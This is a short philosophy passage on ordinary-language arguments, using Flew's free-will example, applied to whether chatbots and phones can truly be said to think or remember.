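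Ordinary-language philosophers, who study how people use words in order to clarify philosophical problems, argue that people can be wrong about facts but can't all be wrong about what "choose" means, because its meaning depends on how they use it. In 1955 Antony Flew gave the example of a man who, under no pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry. Flew argued that we learn what "of one's own free will" means from cases like this, so a philosopher who claims that nobody ever acts of their own free will misunderstands the phrase. If children now learn the word "think" partly from chatbots that display "Thinking..." before they answer, chatbots could become one of the standard examples of thinking. By the same argument, it would then be a mistake to deny that chatbots think, just as it is a mistake to deny that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings.

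The reply is right about meaning, but it doesn't make every common description true. We could correctly extend "fly" to aeroplanes because anyone can see that they stay up and move through the air, and the word implied little else. When the court treated the sow as able to make an informed choice, it implied that she could understand what she was doing, which was false. So to judge whether a description of a machine is true, we need to know what speakers infer from it and whether those inferences are true of the machine.

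"My phone remembers Novak's number" is literally true if it implies only that the phone will produce the number on request, and even Searle could agree with it without changing his position. If "my phone is thinking" still implies some awareness, it is true only if the phone is aware. People may one day stop inferring awareness from that sentence. It could then become true without any change in the phone, but it would no longer mean what Searle denied.
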